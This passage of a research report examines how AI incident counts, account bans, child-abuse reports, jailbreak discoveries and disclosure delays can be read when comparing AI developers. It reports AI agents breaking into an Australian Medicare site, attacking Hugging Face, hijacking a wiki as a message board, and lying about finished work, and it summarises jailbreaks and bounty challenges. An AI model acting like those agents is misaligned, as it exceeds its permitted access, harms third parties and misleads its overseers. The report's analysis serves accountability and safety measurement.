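Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of incidents in the two databases, and m is the number that appear in both. Suppose the first database has 45 incidents, the second has 40, and nine are in both. The first database contains nine of the second's 40, or 22.5%, so it probably contains about 22.5% of all incidents. The estimated total is 45 × 40 ÷ 9, or 200.

The calculation works only if an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Two databases that both rely on the news don't meet this condition. Suppose that 200 incidents happen, journalists cover 60 of them, and both databases draw only on that coverage. If one records 45 of the 60 and the other records 40, they will have about 30 in common. The formula then gives 45 × 40 ÷ 30, or 60, which is the number of incidents that reached the news and leaves out the other 140. If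 two companies had the same number of incidents, the one with more coverage would still get a higher estimate, so the correction would not remove the bias.

The gap can be huge, as in the self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues, which had six individual cases for 2025 from one news database and three from another. If the two sources had one case in common, the formula would give a total of 18. With two in common it would give nine, and with none it would give no answer. The researchers estimated 4 million bad conversations. Most of those would never have become news stories, so comparing news databases could not recover them.

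Sources can also overlap too little. A developer's internal tests and users' posts on X cover such different events that hardly any incident could appear in both, so the estimated total would be far too high. Each duplicate that the analyst fails to recognise also lowers m and raises the estimate.

The most promising sources would cover the same use but detect incidents in different ways. A developer's monitoring system and its customers' complaints might do this for a single product, but outsiders would need access to both to match their records. Both would still miss incidents that neither the monitoring system nor the customers could recognise, such as a convincing lie about finished work.

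Having many kinds of reporter can also improve coverage directly. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Similar coverage may be harder to reach for AI agents, because their mistakes may leave only a line in a private log, whereas a bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass.

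### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report could reduce the differences between open and secretive companies. The table shows the main duties in the European Union, California and New York, as Mengesha and colleagues describe them.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
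| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |

In the EU AI Act, a provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. "High-risk" covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, and the duties for those systems start when the Act's high-risk rules take effect. "Systemic risk" refers to the most capable general-purpose models.

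Like the two state laws, the EU Act doesn't require public reports. Companies report to different authorities, which don't have to combine the reports or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. Wei and Heim include China, where a 2023 regulation makes companies report "illegal content" to the government. The disagreement may be over whether a forbidden output counts as an incident. Either way, reports of content a government prohibits would be poor evidence about alignment.

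These laws would help most with severe events that a company already knows about. An agent deleting one person's emails would probably fall below the thresholds in California and New York, and so would many of the incidents on METR's list. A regulator might eventually be able to compare a few companies on very serious incidents, but customers and researchers couldn't check the comparison. California's rules for driverless cars work better for comparing companies because they cover every collision and the reports are public.

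Requiring people to report incidents also doesn't ensure that they recognise them. One reason for the 14% coverage found in the US inspection was that hospital staff didn't know which events counted as harm. In England, general practices must report incidents that cause severe harm and are advised to report near misses too. Yet *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* gives a total of 8,383 reports for the year to September 2017, about one per practice. Primary care staff in London told interviewers that they had too little time to report and saw few benefits in it.

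The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, favours combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. Its *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* argues that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It also recommends a standard classification and an independent agency to investigate incidents. The standard classification may matter most for a ranking, because without it one company could report ten similar failures as ten incidents while another reported them as one.

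### How companies would respond to a ranking

If customers or insurers chose models by incident count, the easiest way for a company to improve its ranking would be to publish less. It could replace case descriptions with percentages, share incidents only anonymously, or review fewer transcripts. These changes wouldn't make its models behave better, and some would make their problems harder to find.

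Wei and Heim describe a general conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them. Few reporting systems do both, because people are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them. One solution is to have a voluntary system for learning and a separate channel for complaints that could lead to an audit. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

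Another solution is to reward disclosure. England's healthcare regulator, the Care Quality Commission, treats a provider's willingness to report incidents and learn from them as a sign of safety. A ranking of AI developers could do the same by giving credit for detailed reports and leaving companies that report nothing unranked instead of putting them at the top. A good reason to do this is that a published incident lets other developers look for the same flaw in their own models. METR could study 21 of its 44 cases only because Anthropic had described them.

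A company that reports openly can still have a badly behaved model, and credit for honesty shouldn't hide that. Mythos 5 did poorly in AISI's cyber tests as well as in Anthropic's own. A ranking should therefore score disclosure separately from behaviour. The disclosure score also shouldn't depend on the number of reports, or a company could earn credit by reporting dozens of trivial incidents while withholding a serious one.

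Completeness would be a better measure, and an outside reviewer could test it. Suppose a reviewer searches a random sample of a company's logs and finds 50 incidents, 40 of which the company had disclosed. That is about 80% of what a careful search can find, so an analyst could divide the company's published count by 0.8. If a competitor had disclosed only 10%, the analyst would divide its count by 0.1. According to Mills, Anthropic has already commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. To correct a ranking, reviewers would have to search the competitors' logs in the same way and publish the share each company had disclosed.

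## Reading account bans and other abuse statistics

Developers already search their own logs for abuse, and some publish part of what they find. Anthropic, for instance, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). That number could reflect a dangerous model or a vigilant company.

A ban usually starts with an automated detector. It may be a classifier, a model that scores text or images for signs of abuse, and it may also use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known illegal images. The company chooses a threshold, and the detector flags whatever scores above it. Staff may then review the flag before the company warns the user, closes the account or refers the case to the authorities. A company can stop at any step, as OpenAI did when it banned the account of the future Tumbler Ridge suspect but didn't alert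 the police. Other cases begin with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that started with a lead from WhatsApp.

Companies report different things. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for child-safety reports and government requests, but no total for banned accounts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains separate moderation figures that EU law requires. OpenAI's threat reports describe networks of accounts that worked together. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the group's own research and break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. A later edition also covers misuse of non-Google tools, according to Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page.

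| Publication | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transparency hub | Banned accounts | 11.4 million, January–June 2026 |
| OpenAI's child-safety figures | Reports to a US clearinghouse | 126,597, January–June 2026 |
| OpenAI's EU figures | Moderation actions, including warnings | Removing one item and closing the account make two actions |
| OpenAI's threat reports | Networks of accounts | Two in the June 2026 report |
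| Google's threat reports | Cases of attackers using AI | An exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop |

These units cannot be converted into one another. OpenAI (2025) counted over 40 networks since February 2024, and the gap between that total and Anthropic's millions of bans does not show that abuse of ChatGPT is rare. OpenAI warns that even its EU figures may not be comparable between services or from one period to the next.

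### Why a better detector can find more abuse

Suppose 10,000 of a service's 10 million accounts (0.1%) are abusive. The service's detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

**flagged accounts = (80% × 10,000) + (0.5% × 9,990,000) = 8,000 + 49,950 = 57,950**

The detector clears 99.5% of honest users, but only about 14% of the accounts it flags are abusive. Honest accounts outnumber abusive ones by 999 to one, so even a 0.5% error rate among them produces far more flags than the real abuse does. Changing the detector also changes the number of flagged accounts, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

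| Detector | Abusive accounts caught | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Abusive share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.5% | 57,950 | 14% |
| More sensitive | 95% | 0.5% | 59,450 | 16% |
| More sensitive, with a lower threshold | 95% | 2% | 209,300 | 5% |
| Fewer false alarms | 80% | 0.05% | 12,995 | 62% |

The service has 10,000 abusive accounts in every row, yet the number of flags varies 16-fold. Catching more abusers raises the number of flags slightly, and cutting false alarms lowers it by more than three quarters, even though both changes are improvements.

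If reviewers made no mistakes, they would remove every false alarm, leaving 8,000 bans from the original detector and 9,500 from the more sensitive one. A company that had caught only 20% of abusers would have banned 2,000, so moving to the original detector would quadruple its bans even if its users and model stayed the same.

Anthropic's bans have risen much faster than that. The table starts with the figures for late 2024, from Anthropic (2025).

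| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last half-year. More users, more abuse or better detection could each explain part of this, but Anthropic also now lists more reasons for a ban. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The hub doesn't divide the total by reason, so someone in an unsupported country who asks Claude for a recipe could be counted with fraudsters.

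The share of successful appeals more than tripled. This could be because Anthropic had started to flag more honest users or because reviewers had become more generous. Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, so the 11% success rate can't be applied to bans that weren't appealed. An honest user may not bother to appeal, and a spammer with hundreds of accounts can open another instead.

### Reports of child abuse material

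US companies that learn of suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children or child sex trafficking must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to law enforcement. The reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 AI-linked reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

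In July 2025, the New York Times presented the increase as a flood of AI-generated images, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The newspaper counted 485,000 AI-linked reports for the first half of the year, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. A ranking of models by these reports would have put Amazon's last, with about five times as many as OpenAI's.

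Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before using them for training, and reported whatever matched known abuse material. None of its reports concerned anything its models had produced. The company told Bloomberg this in January 2026, in a story The Star also published as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon added that it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives.

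In its review of 2025, Amazon says that human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports from training data. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted them. The detector could produce this many without being especially inaccurate, because Amazon had scanned billions of items. If the total was two billion, the scan raised one false alarm for about every 1,800 items.

NCMEC has since divided the AI-linked reports for 2025 by what they involved.

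| What the reports involved | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who put an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to generate abuse material | Over 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
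| Too little information to tell | Over 133,000 |

About three quarters of the reports came from scanning training data. Only the 7,000 clearly concern AI-made material, and these include reports of possession, so the company that filed a report may not have run the model that made the image. The 30,000 are attempts, and there is no figure for how many succeeded.

Companies can also fail to tick the box on the form when material is AI-made. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled only about 11,000.

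Pfefferkorn concluded from the Amazon story that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume". That now looks too optimistic. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists over 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate such material, although about four fifths of these are the uploads without a prompt. NCMEC's account has also changed. In January one of its officials told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had filed "a handful" of reports from training data, but the later breakdown lists more than 12,000.

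### Comparing companies' reports

Comparisons between companies are still unfair when training data is left out. OpenAI filed 947 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 a year later, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a WIRED story from December 2025. The company attributed the increase to greater review capacity, new ways to upload images and a growing number of users, none of which concerns how its models respond. It filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and notes that several reports may concern the same user or image.

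Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it used only hash matching, and filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, after it had added classifiers. The classifiers for new material explain little of the increase, since they account for only 2,018 of the 2026 reports. Another 12,614 (84%) came from hash matches, which means the images were already in a database of known material. Claude can't have created those images, so most of the reports record what people uploaded.

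OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in that half-year. To compare even the companies' users, let alone their models, an analyst would need to know how many images people uploaded to each company's products and what share each company scanned. Google can't be included in the comparison because it doesn't say how many of its reports to NCMEC are related to AI.

The reports also differ in quality. NCMEC lists 12 companies for which more than half of the reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. They include Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Amazon and xAI had improved by early 2026. A count of reports doesn't measure their quality, and a company that sends a few detailed reports may do more for children than one that sends a million unusable ones.

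### What the model did before the ban

A correct ban shows that a user broke the rules and that the company noticed, but not whether the model helped. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that received varying amounts of help. ChatGPT wrote social-media comments that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, but refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. When a user asked for a system to monitor public opinion online, it gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

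OpenAI banned the accounts in all of these cases, so the number of bans doesn't show whether the model helped, refused or partly answered. It also includes bans involving requests that a well-aligned model might reasonably fulfil. For example, a comment about electricity prices is ordinary political speech, and the deception was in posting it from fake American accounts. ChatGPT may have had no way to know about those accounts, but OpenAI's investigators could compare accounts and look at posts on X.

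A more cautious model could even lead to more bans. If a company sends refused requests to its reviewers, they will see more accounts when the model refuses more often. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help discrediting Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's record of malicious use includes the case, although ChatGPT refused, as OpenAI wanted.

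### The share of harmful requests fulfilled

For comparing models, it would be much more useful to know how often each one helps when someone asks for something harmful:

**fulfilled share = harmful requests fulfilled ÷ comparable harmful requests received**

Suppose Model A receives 100,000 harmful requests and fulfils 2,000, while Model B receives 10,000 and fulfils 1,000. A fulfils twice as many requests as B, but that is only 2% of those it receives, compared with 10% for B. Measuring this share before and after the company's filters act would also separate the model's behaviour from the effect of its safeguards. If B's filters stopped 900 of its 1,000 harmful answers, only 1% of requests would succeed, and B's product might be safer than A's even though its model fulfils a larger share of harmful requests.

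Neither Anthropic's hub nor OpenAI's transparency page gives this share. OpenAI's grading of how its models handle conversations about self-harm comes fairly close, but it covers only one kind of request, and OpenAI chose the conversations itself.

The share of harmful requests that a model fulfils is hard to compare between companies because the published figure depends on which requests each company detects. Many harmful requests are blunt and easy to refuse, while others hide their purpose. Suppose a model receives 9,000 blunt requests and fulfils 1% of them, and receives 1,000 disguised requests and fulfils 40%. It has fulfilled 490 of 10,000, or 4.9%. If the company's detector recognises only the blunt requests, the published share will be 1%. If a better detector also finds half of the disguised ones, the share will rise to about 3%, so better detection will make the company look three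 times worse.

Companies would therefore have to draw random samples from all their traffic, not just from flagged accounts, and use the same graders and harm categories. They would also need a rule for partial answers, such as the advice on storing data. Even then, skilled attackers might prefer a more capable model, which would then receive harder requests than other models.

### What confirmed misuse can still reveal

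A single confirmed case can matter more than any of these totals. Google reported the first attacker it had found using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Anthropic's hub lists a report on what the company calls the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. If investigators can show which model did the work and what information it had, such a case proves that the model's training and safeguards failed on something serious, which even a million closed spam accounts wouldn't prove.

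This is a good reason to read threat reports closely and to ask what a developer changed afterwards, but a weaker reason to rank that developer below another that has published no such case. Attackers may also use different models at different points in one operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, so the company that catches them may not be the one whose model helped most.

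Abuse records may leave out people who leave after a refusal, which hides some of a model's successes. They also hide its worst failures, because they don't include people who get what they wanted without triggering a detector. These gaps are largest for open-weight models. According to OpenAI, China's online influence work emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own machines.

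## Reading jailbreaks found after release

Abuse records don't include people who get past a model's safeguards unnoticed. Security researchers look for ways around those safeguards, and sometimes publish a jailbreak after a model's release. A new jailbreak shows that the model has a weakness, but not that anyone has used it to do harm or that the model is worse than its rivals.

The AI Incident Database files unrealised harms as issues, not incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of a report that slight changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. The report counts as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. By the same rule, a jailbreak that a researcher reports to the developer is an issue, and one that a criminal uses in an attack is part of an incident, so adding them together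 would mix weaknesses with actual harms.

Counts of known jailbreaks also need a different denominator from incident counts, because they depend mostly on how hard people have searched for jailbreaks, whereas the number of incidents depends on how much people use the model.

### Why Claude Fable 5 was suspended

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

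A jailbreak seems to have caused the suspension. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. ITPro's report, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, also links the suspension to a claimed jailbreak risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

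This was a real gap in the safeguards, but it is weak evidence of how Fable 5 compares with other models, because they would do the same thing when asked. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. According to the June statement, other public models could find such vulnerabilities without any bypass.

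Strict safeguards can easily increase the number of jailbreaks found in a model. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and each kind of request that a filter blocks creates another possible jailbreak. A model with no restrictions can't be jailbroken, so a ranking by fewest jailbreaks would put it first.

The account of how severe the finding was comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The company says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

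### What a raw count measures

The security company 0DIN tried its catalogue of jailbreaks on Fable 5 at launch, and its paper *One jailbreak made headlines* reports that 11 of them worked within hours. Yet at the end of June Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, and considered all the jailbreaks reported by then minor. Fable 5's jailbreak count for that month could be 11 or zero, depending on which jailbreaks are counted.

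A story that a model was "broken within a day" may reflect how many people tried that day and how many old techniques they had to try. 0DIN calls its count of 11 a minimum and expects it to rise once tens of thousands of researchers in its community have access. A model from an obscure company could have the same weaknesses without anyone looking for them.

People who study software security had this argument years ago. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, complained that analysts misused counts of software vulnerabilities to decide which of two products was more secure. They maintained two of the databases that supplied the counts, and they described four biases:

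| Bias | How it arises in software | What it could do to a jailbreak count |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Researchers choose which product to examine and how | Famous models get more scrutiny |
| Publication | Researchers choose what to disclose | Some jailbreaks stay private |
| Abstraction | One database gives ten flaws one entry, another gives them ten | Ten wordings of one trick count once or ten times |
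| Measurement | Someone misjudges whether a flaw is real or how serious it is | A trivial bypass counts as a dangerous one |

A few people can change these counts a lot. Starting in 2012, two researchers caused a huge spike in the count for a single product. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping the flaws he found private because they gave his new business an advantage. A decision like this lowers the count without making any product safer.

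Deciding what counts as a single jailbreak is particularly awkward because prompts are so easy to reword. For incidents, McGregor and colleagues file near-identical cases as "variants" of the first one if they have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. A fair count of jailbreaks would need a similar rule, applied in the same way to every model.

Rewards and access also affect how many jailbreaks are reported. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted researchers free access to a model to look for universal jailbreaks. A company that offers neither money nor access will probably hear about fewer. A programme can also lower the count if it runs before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard system that the company hadn't yet released. Any weakness that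 Anthropic found and fixed this way would be missing from the record after release.

### Severity and patches

Christey and Martin point out that a product with twice as many vulnerabilities as another may have mostly minor ones. Analysts frequently give a vague report the worst possible score because they can't rule the worst out. Software vulnerabilities have a standard scoring system, but AI companies have no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and the proposal has four criteria.

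| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow task | Works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known online |

The Amazon finding would score low for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same work. That seems reasonable, although a company that helps write the scale has an interest in how its own jailbreaks score. The criterion also makes a jailbreak's severity depend on which other models are available, so if a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, every jailbreak of Fable 5 would be rated less severe.

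Patches cause a different problem because a patched model usually keeps its name. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable 5 was therefore a different system in July than in early June, and a list of jailbreaks under that name may mix the two. An analyst should record when each jailbreak was found and which safeguards were running, then check whether it still works. Developers can't patch copies of open-weight models that other people run, so old jailbreaks of those models may work indefinitely.

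### Dividing by the effort of finding them

A better comparison divides discoveries by the time that skilled people spent looking:

**discovery rate = jailbreaks found ÷ expert hours spent searching**

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks found | 2 | 1 |
| Expert hours | 4,000 | 50 |
| Jailbreaks per 1,000 hours | 0.5 | 20 |

A has twice as many jailbreaks as B, but B's discovery rate is 40 times as high. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap, even with only three discoveries. If the models were equally hard to break, the chance of any of the three falling within B's 50 hours would be only about 4%.

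The hours counted must include searches that found nothing. Anthropic says that government testers, outside organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours, finding none would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. One took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The other required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much work. The report doesn't name the systems and says its purpose isn't to compare particular models or developers.

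AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a ranking can distinguish these systems by how long each took to break, but not by whether anyone has broken it.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on what the testers ask for. Xander Davies of AISI reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the one between the two systems. If one company's model were tested on biology and another's on fraud, the difference in times would reflect the topics more than the models. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, also found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

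Expert hours are also hard to compare over time because testers' tools change. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool may need far less time than one without it, so a newer model could look weaker only because its testers were better equipped.

### Results from bounty programmes

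Bounties could provide much larger samples. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited people to make Claude answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels of the challenge with a single universal jailbreak.

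Participants found one universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats with Claude, but a chat could be a careful attack or a few seconds of idle curiosity, so the hours spent matter more than the number of chats. If participants averaged one hour each, the rate would be about three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. At ten hours each, it would be about 0.3. Participants probably also varied a lot in skill. The $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak went only to the first person or team to find one, which may have discouraged others from continuing.

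Even one company's programmes are hard to compare. Anthropic's 2025 programmes concerned weapons, while its 2026 programme for Fable 5 covers potential cyber jailbreaks, which needn't be universal. The 2026 programme could easily collect more reports even if its model had better safeguards. To rank developers, an organiser would have to offer the same reward for the same task on each company's model and log the hours testers spent.

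### What software vulnerability data did allow

Vulnerability reports can still support a narrower conclusion about one product. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritised security. The reports didn't include how many people had searched, for how long or with what skill, so the researchers couldn't calculate a discovery rate per hour. Instead, they followed the code that already existed when version 2.3 came out in 1998.

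Reported vulnerabilities in that code fell from 58 in the first half of the next seven and a half years to 28 in the second half, a statistically significant drop. A model fitted to the intervals between reports estimated that 67.6% of the old code's vulnerabilities had been found. This is decent evidence that the code was becoming safer, unless people had lost interest in searching it. A later paper by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, although newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code.

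AI models rarely stay the same long enough to study this way. Fable 5 was available for three days before its suspension and had a new classifier within a month. Also, fixing a software bug leaves fewer old bugs to find, but a filter that blocks one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working.

Schechter had earlier proposed comparing products directly through a market in undiscovered vulnerabilities. The price of a vulnerability would approximate the cost of the labour needed to find it, so the product with cheaper vulnerabilities would be easier to break. AI bounties are a crude version of this market because the developer sets the price. Still, if a well-publicised offer of $25,000 for a universal jailbreak went unclaimed for a year, that would suggest that finding one costs more than $25,000.

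### Does resisting jailbreaks count as alignment?

There is a reasonable case that a jailbreak reflects on a model's alignment, since a model that complies with one isn't doing what its developer intended. The UK government's announcement of AISI's findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes safeguards as protections "to make sure AI behaves as intended", which is close to a definition of alignment.

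The case against treating jailbreaks as evidence of misalignment is that the user, not the model, supplies the harmful intention, and much of the defence lies outside the model. AISI found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. In a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. More resistance can also mean worse alignment in one respect, because a filter that blocks ordinary debugging frustrates users with legitimate intentions.

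The right view depends on what failed. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* distinguishes getting a model to abandon a refusal from defeating an external classifier. An abandoned refusal is some evidence about the model's own behaviour, though even a well-meaning model can be tricked, while a defeated classifier is evidence about the safeguards. A ranking of models without their external safeguards should therefore use only tests run with the external filters switched off.

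## Allowing for harms that surface late

Outsiders got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards within hours of its release, but incidents often take months to become public. A newer model can therefore look better than an older one simply because its incidents have had less time to come out.

### From use to a database entry

Four delays separate a model's use from a database entry: from use to harm, from harm to detection, from detection to disclosure, and from disclosure to the entry. When an agent deletes a file, the harm is immediate, but an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot can take months to develop.

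An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in 2026, and the incident surfaced late because detection and disclosure were slow. The agent was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent had difficulty getting the figures, then took unauthorised steps that gave it access to internal files and credentials. The site holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

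The break-in took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it about 58 days later, in mid-August, while reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face attack. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the company told the agency responsible on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Australia's prime minister announced the break-in on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have responded better.

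Abraham and colleagues suggest legal deadlines for reporting incidents, ranging from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. If the deadline were counted from when a company noticed an incident, a 15-day limit would have meant Australia was warned only about 11 days sooner, and it would not have shortened the 58 days before OpenAI noticed.

Published figures on delay usually leave out the time between the first report of an incident and its entry in a database. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page, for example, defines reporting lag as the time from an incident to the publication of the first report about it. An analyst could estimate the additional wait for a database entry from the database's day-by-day calendar of submissions.

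Anyone who relies on a copy of the database faces a further delay. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts the database's totals up to 2024. Its April 2025 version listed the next update for May 2026. Our World in Data also warns that the database keeps revising its totals for past years, so two people can correctly quote different figures for the same year.

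### Six cases from 2026

Most of the dates in this table come from the Associated Press timeline. Anthropic's disclosure dates its earliest incidents to April, and OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July.

| Case | Happened | Developer or attempt made public | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8–10 days | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
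| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic published a report |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare site | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days | The prime minister announced it |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 30 July | 91–120 days for an April incident | Anthropic reviewed old tests |
| Gemini at three companies | May | 18 September | 110–140 days | The Wall Street Journal asked Google |
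| Unidentified agents on a Canadian archives site | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 123 and 111 days | Transluce found the attempts |

The Hugging Face attack became public fastest, probably because the victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion itself. Even then, the public learned of the attack before learning whose agents were responsible, so an analyst reading the news on 17 July could have recorded an incident but not counted it against OpenAI. The Canadian attempts still can't count against any developer.

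Google's delay is harder to interpret. The Associated Press doesn't say when the company noticed what Gemini had done, so the delay could reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

In another case, agents hijacked a German website that anyone could edit and used it as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September, after Reuters had published a story about it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. If the employees are right, much of this delay was deliberate, and a statistical curve cannot predict delays of that kind.

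The table can't show the longest delays, because it contains only incidents that have already been disclosed. Anthropic's fourth incident, an older one disclosed in September, would have been missing from a table made in August.

### Harms that build up over months

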